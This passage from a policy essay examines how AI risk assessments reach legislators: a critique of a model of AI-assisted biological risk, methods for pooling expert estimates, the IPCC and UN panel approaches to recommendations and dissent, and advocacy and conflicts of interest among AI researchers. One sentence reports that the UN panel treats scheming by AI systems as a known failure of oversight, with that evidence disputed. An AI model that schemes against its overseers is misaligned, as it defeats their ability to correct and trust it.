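Righetti assumes that better odds of success would double the number of non-biologists who try. Without that assumption, the table's figures give an annual risk of about 0.7 per cent instead of 1.1, so nearly half of the increase comes from a guess about motives that no laboratory trial can test.

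Righetti calls the headline figures "expected deaths", but they are medians. A few simulated disasters are so large that the average must be well above the median. Even multiplying 0.15 per cent by 2.5 million gives 3,750, not 2,000. If the simulated deaths follow a log-normal distribution, a common skewed curve, the stated range implies an average about four times the median. Legislators who compare costs with average losses need the average, so under the model's own assumptions the headline figures understate the case for safeguards.

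There are also smaller errors. The summary tables describe the third factor as the share of people who would be caught or stopped, but the multiplication works only if it is the share who get through. The figure for non-biologists is 33 per cent in one table and 26 per cent in others.

Six specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. For some factors, one reviewer's 5th-to-95th-percentile range did not overlap with another's. Righetti reports that the group medians were similar to the model's. This holds for the level of risk, but the specialists' estimate of marginal risk, which matters most for AI policy, was about a sixth of Righetti's. Their median rose from 5,000 deaths a year to 7,000 with AI help, while Righetti's rose from 2,000 to 14,000. The reviewers had read Righetti's reasoning and figures before giving their own, which probably pulled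 their answers closer together.

The chance that a release becomes an epidemic is the hardest factor to check. In a separate, larger survey, answers about whether a suitable virus design exists fell into two clusters. Righetti therefore gave that survey little weight and relied heavily on private conversations with experts. Righetti withheld some details for security. Even so, the model meets much of Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for an explanation. Righetti put it online, where a legislator's staff can change any factor and see how the result changes.

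### Combining experts' answers

Most assessments end up with several estimates and need one figure for the summary. Suppose five experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1, 1, 5, 20 and 50 per cent. The mean is 15 per cent and the median is 5. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. To calculate it, the assessor turns each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

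(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0526 × 0.25 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.042.

Converted back into a probability, that is 0.042 / 1.042, or about 4 per cent.

The rules react very differently to extreme answers.

| Rule | Original answers | If the lowest is 0.001% instead of 0.1% | If the highest is 90% instead of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15% | 15% | 23% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 4% | 1.6% | 6% |

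Each rule suits a different view of why the experts disagree. If one of the five is right and the assessor has no idea which, each gets a fifth of the weight, and the mean is the correct probability. If all five are reading the same evidence with random error, and are as likely to be ten times too low as ten times too high, the geometric mean of odds makes more sense. The geometric mean fails if any expert answers zero, because the result is then zero whatever the others think. Forecasters debating the essay *Dissolving AI Risk* saw good reasons to use the geometric mean of odds by default, but also a reasonable case for the simple mean.

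In the 2022 tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, which is some evidence for using the median. But that result comes from short-term questions, and nobody can run the same check on catastrophes. A median can also hide disagreement. Righetti summarised the reviewers' ranges by taking the median of their 5th percentiles and the median of their 95th, which can produce a moderate range even when the individual ranges lie far apart.

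If a measure is worth its cost only when the probability exceeds 10 per cent, the mean of 15 per cent supports it and the other two results do not. Supporters will argue for the mean and opponents for the geometric mean of odds, and both will have equally good arguments. Assessors should therefore choose and publish the rule for combining answers before they collect any, and then print all five answers beside the result.

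## Separating findings from recommendations and recording disagreement

Legislators who learn how likely a harm is will also want to know what to do about it, but most international assessments deliberately make no recommendations. They follow a rule from climate science that a report should be "policy-relevant" but not "policy-prescriptive", meaning that it informs a decision without recommending one. The UN's scientific panel on AI adopted this rule but broke it several times in its first report.

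### Where the rule comes from

The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, published its first assessment in 1990. One of the working groups for that assessment debated what governments should do about climate change. Most of the participants came from rich countries, and several developing countries did not want such a body to settle climate policy. In the same year, the UN gave the climate negotiations to a separate committee, and the IPCC increasingly presented itself as a purely scientific body.

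The IPCC (2010) said its goal was to provide "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive information". Under the IPCC (2013) principles, reports should be neutral on policy, but authors may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. For example, they can estimate what a carbon tax would cost and how far it would cut emissions without saying whether a country should have one. *Policy directed by science*, from Brazil's climate panel (PBMC), reports that the IPCC authors who work on cutting emissions like to compare themselves to mapmakers who draw the routes and leave governments to choose one.

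The UN copied this division for AI. Its Panel assesses the evidence, and governments discuss policy in a separate Global Dialogue. According to the UN transcript of the report's launch, the Panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio distinguished truth from preferences and argued that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He also feared that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, thought that leaving out recommendations made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila.

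Separating findings from recommendations may also protect the findings from attack. If a report recommends licences for AI developers because AI is dangerous, a company that opposes licences has a reason to dispute the finding of danger, which it might otherwise have left alone.

People disagree about where findings end and recommendations begin. In 2001 IPCC authors published a diagram, later known as the "burning embers", that used deepening colours to show how risks grow as the planet warms. A reviewer for the US government thought it came too close to prescribing policy, while other reviewers thought it understated the danger. An AI assessor who colours one risk red and another amber should expect the same complaints, because the colours imply a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

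### Three reports and the rule

The UN panel states the rule three times in its July 2026 report, but it calls a UN-based platform for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". "Promising" is mild praise, and it looks awkward coming from a UN body with a UN secretariat, even though the panel lists other venues. The panel also writes that "a balanced approach to AI governance" would combine binding laws with voluntary measures such as codes of ethics. Calling this combination "balanced" turns a description into advice, because legislators generally want their approach to be balanced.

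Other passages openly recommend policy. The Panel writes that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems" and that AI agents are a change that "demands action". In its chapter on democracy, it calls moving from moderating content to regulating the systems that produce and spread it "the most urgent governance shift required". Yet the Panel acknowledges elsewhere that evidence on whether governance measures work "remains thin". It therefore had little basis for ranking one kind of regulation as the most urgent, even if its mandate had allowed this.

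Bengio and colleagues separated findings from recommendations more carefully in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report has about 50 pages on managing risks, including companies' practices, technical safeguards and society's ability to withstand harm, but makes no specific policy recommendations. For example, it reports that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, that most such efforts are voluntary, and that a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. It leaves legislators to decide whether to do the same.

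Even a list can steer its readers, who are unlikely to choose a measure it leaves out. The Safety Report also opens with forewords by British and Indian ministers, who did not have to follow the rule. India's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, calls fair access to computing power and data "essential". A hurried reader could quote that as the scientists' finding.

Gladstone AI's 2024 report for the US State Department combined its findings with an action plan that included a new federal agency to license the most powerful models. This format is more useful to an official who has already decided to act, and it is clearly not a neutral review. But readers cannot easily tell whether the authors proposed strong measures because of the danger they found, or already wanted those measures and stressed the danger to justify them. A commissioner who wants both findings and a plan can order them from different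 authors and publish the findings before anyone writes the plan.

### Turning a recommendation into a condition

Most prescriptive sentences depend on an unstated aim. To fix one, the assessor states the aim, gives the evidence that the measure would serve it, and adds the main drawback or a competing aim. The table does this for three of the UN panel's sentences.

| The Panel's wording | A conditional version |
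|---|---|
| A UN-based platform is "one promising option" | If governments want continuous talks that every state can join, a UN platform could provide them. If they want quick agreement among the few countries that build the most advanced AI, a smaller forum may suit them better. |
| "Legal incentives are needed" for safer systems | If the aim is to make chatbots safer for people in crisis, legal penalties would give companies a reason to act, though at some cost to them and their users. There is little evidence on how much harm the penalties would prevent. |
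| The "most urgent governance shift required" is from content to systems | If the aim is to limit how well AI persuades people, rules on training could matter, because additional training has made models up to 51% more persuasive. It is uncertain whether such rules would work better than moderating content. |

The last row shows why the exercise is useful, because it exposes a gap that the original sentence hid. The 51 per cent figure is good evidence that training affects persuasion, but it doesn't show whether a law on training would succeed.

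The formula that compares a measure's cost with the loss it prevents is also conditional advice. A committee can use it to see exactly what it has to decide, without being given a recommendation.

An assessor can still abuse the conditional form. The sentence "If the aim is to avoid a catastrophe, licensing is the best option" is a recommendation in practice, because no legislator will openly reject that aim. Adding a competing aim, such as keeping the market open to small companies, makes the sentence fairer.

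A report can also influence policy through the options it includes. Many of the IPCC's scenarios for limiting warming relied heavily on burning plants for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground, which nobody had proved at the necessary scale. The IPCC did not tell governments to do this, but the technology began to appear in national plans. Critics argued that the scenarios had narrowed the options that governments considered. Similarly, if every option in an AI report involves government testing of models, legislators may never consider making developers liable for damage instead.

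### The case for recommending

At the UN launch, a reporter from the news agency AFP objected that the IPCC had described climate change for decades and "it didn't work", and that many of its experts had therefore begun telling governments what to do. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Ressa conceded that declining to recommend "may sound like a cop-out".

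The reporters had a point, because legislators must vote on particular measures and their staff may not know which ones are possible. If the best-informed people won't discuss remedies, companies and campaign groups will supply them, often with the clauses already drafted. Leaving out remedies can also slant a report, because a reader who finds 50 pages on a danger and none on remedies may conclude that nothing would help, or that only a ban would.

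These arguments strongly support setting out options, but give weaker support for choosing between them. An assessor can compare a reporting rule, compulsory outside testing, licensing and no new law by presenting the evidence on what each would achieve and who would pay for it. "No new law" belongs on the list because it is the outcome if legislators do nothing.

The climate comparison does not show that recommendations would have worked better either. De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, recount that the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C of warming, then asked for a note in the record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. A government that will not endorse the findings is unlikely to follow advice based on them. A legislature that wants advice can ask another body for it, as the US Congress can ask the Government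 Accountability Office.

### Reviewers and their power over the text

The rule is hard to enforce without reviewers who can spot a slanted sentence. But reviewers have interests too, and these matter more when reviewers have more power over the wording.

Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, experts review the first draft of a report, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review the second draft for at least as long. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who cannot be authors or reviewers of the same material. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see what a government asked for and how the authors answered.

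Governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, which usually takes a week. Delegates propose changes, and the authors respond from a podium. If the delegates cannot agree, the chair sends them to a smaller group. They approve the text when nobody else asks to speak. De Pryck and Hulme find that most government comments make the text clearer, and that changing a statement without the authors' consent would expose the IPCC to severe criticism. The main benefit of line-by-line approval is that governments find it hard to dispute the summary in later negotiations.

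The drawback is that delegates also protect their countries' interests. In 2014 they fought over a graph of emissions by countries' income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both could affect the coming climate talks. Some authors complained that the summary for policymakers had become a summary *by* policymakers. That year governments also nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice, but agreed on a text after its authors threatened to resign. *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, from the environmental news site EcoWatch, reports that the United States, China and Saudi Arabia weakened the summary of the IPCC's latest synthesis report.

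The chapters have more protection, because governments accept them as a whole without negotiating each line. But the IPCC (2024) fact sheet on approval allows changes to an accepted chapter if they are needed to make it consistent with the summary, and the IPCC lists these changes in writing. An AI assessment that governments do not have to approve should instead correct the summary when it differs from the chapter.

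The two AI reports give governments much less control.

| | IPCC summary | AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Experts and governments | Subject experts, then government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | Discussion among members, with wider outside consultation to follow |
| Final wording | Governments and authors agree on each line | Writers, led by the chair | Panel members |
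| Disagreement | A footnote or the meeting's minutes can record it | The report need not represent any individual's views | No member has to endorse every point |

The companies that reviewed the Safety Report could correct technical errors that outsiders would miss. Publishing the review comments and replies, as the IPCC does, would let a sceptical legislator check whether any sentence was softened at a developer's request.

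Line-by-line approval would probably be a mistake for a national legislature. Members of opposed parties would negotiate over the findings before they had started on the bill, and AI would change while they argued. Members could instead send written comments on a draft, provided that the assessors publish their replies and decide the final text.

### What "broad consensus" hides

The UN panel describes its report as "a broad consensus among its members" and adds that they need not endorse every point. This is a reasonable way for 40 people to finish a report in about a month and a half. But a legislator cannot tell whether 39 members support a particular finding or only 25.

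Ressa described the report differently at the launch, calling it "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But if members need not endorse every point, the report may include claims that some of them reject, so it may not be a minimum they all agree on. She also said that a group like this builds "toward the center". Building toward the center removes the most reassuring claims as well as the most alarming ones, and the members who worry least may find the result too alarming.

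Consensus can make a report too cautious. In its 2007 assessment, the IPCC gave little weight to new and uncertain research on how ice sheets might collapse, and critics argued that its projections of sea-level rise were too low as a result. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) warned in *The Limits of Consensus* that agreed estimates focus policymakers on the expected outcome, when they also need to know about extreme possibilities that consensus may leave out. Such omissions matter even more for AI catastrophes, because an unlikely outcome can justify a costly measure.

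De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, set out the arguments for and against seeking consensus. A consensus carries authority because people expect scientists who see the same evidence to reach the same conclusion, and opponents can use any visible dissent to suggest that the scientists know nothing. But a group that has to agree may do so too early. Courts and parliaments keep their authority without unanimity, and readers may trust a panel more if they can see that it gave dissenters a fair hearing.

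The case for showing dissent is stronger when the legislature is divided. Opponents of a bill will find the dissenting experts anyway, and the report will look worse if their disagreement seems to have been hidden.

Tucker and colleagues criticised the UN panel for presenting a "smoothed" consensus although its mandate is also to document disagreements. They want the panel to state what level of agreement counts as consensus, explain how it handles minority positions, and present competing views with the evidence for each. The panel partly does this in its economic chapter, where forecasts of AI's effect range from a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output. It does nothing comparable when discussing loss of control of AI, where it treats scheming by AI systems as a known way for oversight to fail, even though researchers at the UK AI Security Institute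 had published a detailed critique of the evidence a year earlier.

Recording dissent makes a report longer and harder to read. If each of 50 findings came with a 100-word objection, the objections would add 5,000 words, far more than the Panel's three-page executive summary. IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process* reports that the IPCC has sometimes left out hotly debated matters to get its main points across. Giving every objection equal space would also make weak ones look as strong as the rest.

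One way to limit the problem may be to follow the IPCC's rules, under which authors should report differing views that have "significant scientific or technical support", along with the arguments for them. Scientific disagreements go in the report itself, and policy disagreements go in the record of the meeting. The IPCC also allows formal minority reports on its summaries, but people rarely use them, and governments dislike being named in a footnote.

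An AI panel could hold a secret vote on the few findings that matter most to a bill, which would make it easier for members to disagree with their employers or governments. It could then report the result in a line such as "Of 40 members, 31 consider the evidence strong, six consider it weak because it comes from laboratory tests, and three did not vote." Legislators can read that in a few seconds, and those who want the full arguments can find them in an annex.

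### From chapter to summary to speech

Most legislators see only the summary of a long report, a news story about it or a quotation from its launch, and the wording can change at each stage. The table follows two of the UN panel's claims through these stages.

| | Pace of AI progress | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter | "potentially accelerating" | Evaluation and governance "are not keeping pace" |
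| Executive summary | "in some areas accelerating" | The gap "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" |
| Launch or website | "It is accelerating" | Safeguards "cannot keep pace" |

Ressa had some basis for the bolder claim about pace, since a chart in the report shows AI's abilities improving nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before. The change in the second column is more serious. On the official web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the Panel's "central warning" is that safeguards cannot keep pace, and Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded, repeated the claim. Changing "are not" to "cannot" implies that governments would fail if they tried to close the lag, whereas the original wording leaves open that they might succeed. The Panel called the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" in its chapter on testing and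 governing AI.

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, introduced the report with the words "Do not wait". According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he presented this as his own lesson and message to governments, then left the co-chairs to explain the findings. A political leader is entitled to give such advice, but Guterres settled the evidence dilemma in favour of acting early, which the executive summary had not done, and he did not mention that early measures may also fail.

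The distinction between his message and the Panel's findings was easy to miss. *AI explained* (Dickinson, 2026), an article on the UN's own news site, reported that the Panel had concluded that rules are struggling to keep pace, under the headline "Why the world needs to act now".

However, the chapters were sometimes at least as bold as the speeches. "Demands action" and "the most urgent governance shift required" both come from chapters, but the Panel left them out of the executive summary. Ressa repeated the second at the launch, calling it the report's "strongest directional claim". A legislator who read only the summary would think the Panel had been more neutral than it was, so checking a report for hidden recommendations requires reading the chapters too.

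Assessors can prevent much of this drift by linking every sentence in the summary and the press release to the passage that supports it. Someone who did not write the publicity should check it against those passages, paying particular attention to words such as "may", "could" and "some". A commissioner can also give the authors a contractual right to correct the press release before it goes out. The authors cannot control what a minister or a Secretary-General says, but they can publish a one-page list of findings in their approved wording for reporters to quote. Authors who give their own opinions at a launch should say so, as Ressa did when she told reporters that she was "speaking not as a panel chair" before urging them to take the issue to the public.

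## How researchers have combined advising with advocacy

The simplest way for a researcher to be both an adviser and an advocate is to say which role they are speaking in. At the UN launch, Ressa said she was not speaking as a panel chair. AI researchers have also resigned from a company, given up shares or joined a report whose approach they had criticised. Experiments with the public suggest that how much advocacy damages a scientist's credibility depends heavily on the kind of advocacy.

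### Pielke's four roles

The usual terms for this problem come from political scientist Roger Pielke Jr.'s book *The Honest Broker* (2007). In its ninth chapter, "Making sense of science in policy and politics," Pielke argues that scientists can choose whether and how to enter politics, and that their choice affects science as well as policy. He distinguishes four roles. The examples from AI are illustrations.

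| Role | What the expert does | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pure scientist | Does research without trying to influence policy | A mathematician who studies why neural networks learn |
| Science arbiter | Answers decision makers' factual questions | An evaluator who tells a committee how often a model refuses dangerous requests |
| Issue advocate | Tries to narrow the choice, often to a single policy | A professor who campaigns for licensing |
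| Honest broker of policy alternatives | Clarifies the options, and sometimes adds to them | An office that compares licensing, liability and no new law |

In a later online series with the same title as the chapter, Pielke doubts that the pure scientist exists, because funders expect research to be useful. He compares the honest broker to a travel website, which shows people where they could go without recommending a destination.

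Pielke considers open advocacy respectable and even essential to democracy. He warns against the "stealth issue advocate", who presents advocacy as neutral science. Both hidden advocacy and an open recommendation in a report give opponents of the policy a reason to attack the science.

An accusation of stealth advocacy is easy to make but hard to disprove, because it concerns hidden motives. Pielke accused the IPCC of stealth advocacy, according to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of his book in Issues in Science and Technology. For an AI assessment, checking the text is more practical than guessing at motives. Readers can see whether the assessment leaves out an obvious option or relies on an unstated aim.

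Pielke also thinks one person can rarely be a good arbiter or honest broker, since everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant. He would give both jobs to committees. His framework doesn't settle what committee members may do in their own time, and this question has been the main difficulty for AI researchers.

### Bengio's two roles

Yoshua Bengio chairs neutral assessments and campaigns for policies in his own name. Bengio (2024) wrote on his website, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, that the interim Safety Report made no policy recommendations, "as requested". He had already signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. In August 2024, between the interim and final versions of the first Safety Report, he joined Geoffrey Hinton and two other professors in a letter supporting SB 1047, the California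 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the following month.

In interviews, Bengio separates his role as chair of the Safety Report from his advocacy. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), published for the launch of the second report, notes that he was speaking as an AI researcher and not as chair when he said that an international agreement was in countries' rational interest.

A ban on advocacy would exclude many of the people who know most about AI risk, and those who remained might hold equally strong opinions privately. Bengio states his opinions openly, so critics can check the report for signs of them.

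However, researchers don't always make clear which role they are speaking in. Transformer's headline quoted Bengio as saying that the ball is "in policymakers' hands", a remark he made while speaking as chair. On his website, he listed among the interim report's main takeaways that "we should take advantage of our collective agency" as soon as possible. This advice is mild, but a reader would reasonably attribute it to the report, which was not supposed to give advice.

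The chair's powers make the problem harder. Bengio recruited sceptics, but the Safety Report has no second chair to balance him. Whoever commissions a report could ask its chair not to endorse particular bills while in the post, but leave them free to discuss the risks in general. In 2024 that rule would have deprived supporters of SB 1047 of Bengio's prominent endorsement, but it would also have removed an easy reason for the bill's opponents to dismiss the Safety Report.

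### Hinton's resignation

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 after about ten years there. He wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly.

While Hinton worked for Google, listeners could wonder whether he was softening a warning to protect his employer or exaggerating what AI could do to promote it. His departure removed that doubt, which no disclosure form can do, and left listeners with only his arguments to judge. He became an open issue advocate and also served as one of many senior advisers to the first Safety Report, where other experts could challenge his views.

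The main objection to resigning in order to speak out is that few researchers can take the risk. Hinton was 75 and famous, but a younger researcher might lose a career. In 2024 it emerged that, under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees who criticised the company risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped those terms after a public outcry. Researchers who leave also lose access to unreleased models, so their knowledge soon goes out of date. If every worried researcher resigned, legislators would hear more warnings but know less about what the newest systems can do.

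### Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047. On 19 July 2024, the online publication Pirate Wires (2024) reported that he had also co-founded Gray Swan, an AI safety company that had launched three days earlier. The article argued that the company's tools seemed well placed to supply the auditing data that the bill would require. Hendrycks gave up his financial stake in the company but kept his roles.

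Six days later, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company also said that it had no position on the bill and would not design products for the bill's audits. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which sympathised with Hendrycks, valued the stake at about $20 million, though any valuation of a new private company is rough. Hendrycks also advises Elon Musk's company xAI, and he told TIME that he took a salary of $1 a year and no shares, also to avoid conflicts of interest.

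Divestment works better than disclosure against a financial conflict, because disclosure leaves readers to guess how much the stake influenced the advice. Hendrycks gave up his stake only after critics had found the conflict, and Fortune (2024) was still recounting the accusation that November, along with his response. He would have been in a stronger position if he had divested before the company launched.

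He still had other interests after divesting. His non-profit had a cause to promote and had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk. These interests are no objection to his lobbying, because his position was well known. They would matter if a legislature asked him to write a neutral assessment, as they mattered for the co-author of the Gladstone report who launched a political committee the day it was published.

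The pressure to divest was also one-sided. Fortune names the investor Marc Andreessen among the bill's opponents. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, owns stakes in many AI companies, and nobody expected him to sell them before giving his opinion. Advocates can have financial interests, but a legislature that asks one side about them should ask the other side too.

### Company ties in California's working group

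Some members of the working group that advised Newsom after the veto had commercial interests in AI. Fei-Fei Li, one of its leaders, had publicly opposed SB 1047. She was also running World Labs, an AI company she had co-founded with others and that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in. Percy Liang of Stanford, who contributed to the group's report, had co-founded Together AI, which sells computing services for open models.

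Founders know things about the industry that academics may not, such as what a reporting rule would cost a small company. Including people who had opposed the vetoed bill probably also made the group's advice easier for Newsom to accept. Yet the group called for more openness from AI companies, which would be surprising if the authors had wanted to protect the industry above all else.

This is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. The law that followed puts its main duties on large developers, so a founder of a smaller company could support those duties with little burden on their own company. A list of company roles, like the one in the leaders' July 2025 article, is useful, but it doesn't show which proposals would help or hurt each company.

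### Critics who joined the Safety Report

The sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contributed to the 2026 Safety Report, as did Stephen Casper, who had criticised demands for more evidence.

Critics who help prepare a report can correct errors before legislators read it, rather than object afterwards. A report is also more credible when its contributors clearly disagree about policy. None of the three had to give up his own position, because the Safety Report need not represent any individual's views.

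Under that same rule, readers cannot tell whether the critics changed whole passages or lost every argument, because their names appear in the list of contributors either way. A campaigner could cite Narayanan's name in support of a finding he rejects. Contributors may also hesitate to criticize a report they helped produce. Letting each contributor publish a short signed comment on the findings they dispute would largely solve these problems, and would show legislators where the critics had come to agree with the other contributors.

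### Experiments on scientists who take sides

The best-known experiment suggests that advocacy does very little harm to scientists' credibility. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues showed American adults a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post attributed to him. Jacobs reports in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* that 1,235 people took part and that each saw one of six posts. In some posts Wilson only discussed evidence, or the risks and benefits of several policies. In others he called for action on climate change in general, lower emissions from coal-fired power stations or more nuclear power stations.

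Only the nuclear post noticeably damaged Wilson's credibility, one of the researchers explained in The Conversation. Conservatives trusted him less than other participants did, whether or not he advocated anything. The researchers did not test statements for or against a political party. Participants saw only Wilson's short advertisement for an interview, not the interview itself or any hostile coverage of it. Climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the results but warned that they were not a "green light" for scientists to say anything they liked, according to the publisher's press release, *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017).

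The experiment could also have missed a small effect. With about 206 people per post, the smallest difference between two posts that it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting was

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 / 206) ≈ 0.28

standard deviations. A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's answers vary. Kotcher's result therefore makes a large loss of credibility unlikely, but a loss of 0.15 would probably have gone unnoticed.

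Supporting a political candidate reduces trust much more. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, studied the journal *Nature*'s 2020 endorsement of Joe Biden for president. In the summer of 2021, Zhang randomly assigned 4,260 American adults to read about either the endorsement or the journal's new visual design. The analysis covered the 3,885 who preferred either Biden or Trump. The table shows how much reading about the endorsement changed their trust, in standard deviations.

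| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 (not significant) |

The loss of trust also made Trump supporters less likely to seek information from *Nature*. Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19. Among Trump supporters, 37 per cent of those who had read about the journal's design asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

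The effect was two to three times as large among Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely as among those who were sure that *Nature* had made one. This fits Pielke's warning, because people seem to react more strongly when a source they had thought neutral takes a side. Zhang measured trust only once, immediately afterwards, so the damage may fade. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024) reran the analysis in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*. They confirmed the loss of trust in *Nature* but found weaker evidence that the loss extended to scientists in general.

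### Newer studies of activism and political posts

Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025), in *Politicized scientists*, found a similar pattern for individuals. They asked 4,000 Americans and 135 journalists to rate invented academics with different political leanings. Participants rated the politically neutral academics as the most credible. The others lost more credibility when their political posts were stronger, especially among people on the opposing political side.

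Protest can also make scientists seem less competent. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, showed Americans descriptions of two environmental scientists, one of them an activist. In the first experiment, with 491 people, the activist went to rallies and wrote to politicians, while the other scientist gave public lectures. Participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65. This difference, 0.15 standard deviations, was probably too small for Kotcher's experiment to detect. Participants agreed with the two scientists' messages about equally.

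The second experiment, with 636 people, featured a scientist whom police had arrested for blocking trains. Participants rated the credibility of the scientist's findings at 6.71 out of 10, which is well above the middle of the scale but below the 8.15 for a scientist who only taught and did research. Trust in the scientist's field fell too, from 5.52 to 5.13 out of 7. The losses were smaller among people on the left and those who already trusted science.

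These figures may exaggerate how much activism lowers a scientist's scores. In the second experiment, the other scientist was described as openly answering questions and giving evidence-based information, which would raise anyone's score. In the first, the activist said there was no strong divide between "my research world and my activist world". Bengio claims to keep such a divide, and the experiments did not test whether doing so helps. Thürmer and colleagues suggest that scientists can reduce the effect by protesting as private citizens, but this is advice rather than a finding.

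Showing concern seems to be much safer. In *Narratives of hope and concern?*, van Eck and van der Meer (2025) showed 882 Americans writing about climate change by an invented professor. He expressed hope, fear or no emotion, and either did or did not include a story about his family in a heat wave. Neither emotion nor the personal story significantly reduced his credibility. An assessor can probably say at a press conference that they are worried without losing credibility.

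### How far the results apply to AI experts

None of these experiments tested an AI researcher, and Americans see AI researchers differently from climate scientists. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* reports a 2025 study in which the public rated AI scientists below climate scientists, mainly because people thought AI research was having unintended consequences. But opinions of AI scientists depended less on party than opinions of climate scientists did. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) likewise found that AI was not a polarised issue, although the parties differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

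AI experts may lose less trust than climate scientists when they support a policy, because neither party yet regards AI regulation as the other party's cause. People also trust AI experts less to begin with. An expert who warns about AI might gain credibility with people who already think AI scientists are careless, though nobody has tested this.

This advantage may not last, because AI policy could become partisan. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed 129 state legislators and studied debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois to see how that could happen. If it does, the results for climate scientists will become a better guide. The experiment on *Nature* already gives anyone writing a commissioned assessment a good reason to stay out of election campaigns.

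The participants were also all members of the public or journalists, while a legislator may have an aide who looks up everything a witness has signed. Experts also care what their colleagues think, which a poll of the public cannot measure. Interviews with 47 climate scientists in *Advocacy* cover the fear that other scientists will doubt an advocate's ability to produce objective work.

When a report goes to a divided legislature, the average effect of advocacy on trust matters less than its effect on the members most likely to object. In a 2024 Pew survey that Thürmer and colleagues cite, 67 per cent of Democrats but only 35 per cent of Republicans thought scientists should take an active part in policy debates. A chair who campaigns could therefore lose the trust of half the committee even while keeping that of most Americans.

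### Stories and facts in legislators' inboxes

Advocates often tell stories, while assessors prefer data. *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) compared the two approaches with American state legislators. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices in late 2021. They randomly varied whether the email contained a story, expert information or only background on the think tank, and whether it presented AI as a matter of economic and international competition or of ethics. They counted who clicked on a link to read more, signed up for an online seminar about AI, or attended it.

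Expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, compared with the background email. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. The ethical and economic versions also did equally well. Offices responded more in better-staffed legislatures and in states with less experience of AI policy.

These percentages are relative increases, so the number of extra readers depends on how many offices responded to the background email. If 3 per cent did, a 34 per cent increase would bring the figure to only about 4 per cent. Clicks also measure attention rather than agreement. In a later article, Schiff and Schiff (2024) went too far in calling stories at least as "persuasive" as expert information, because they had not measured whether any legislator's opinion or vote changed.

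The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT came out, when many legislators had heard little about AI. They now receive far more messages on the subject, so a single email may achieve less. The sender was a think tank, so the results do not show how legislators would respond to a named scientist or to an official assessment they had requested.

The kind of story may also matter. One of the stories was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. But Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes other email trials with lawmakers in which telling someone else's story about substance use did not improve engagement and sometimes reduced it. The researchers suspected that such stories seemed inauthentic.

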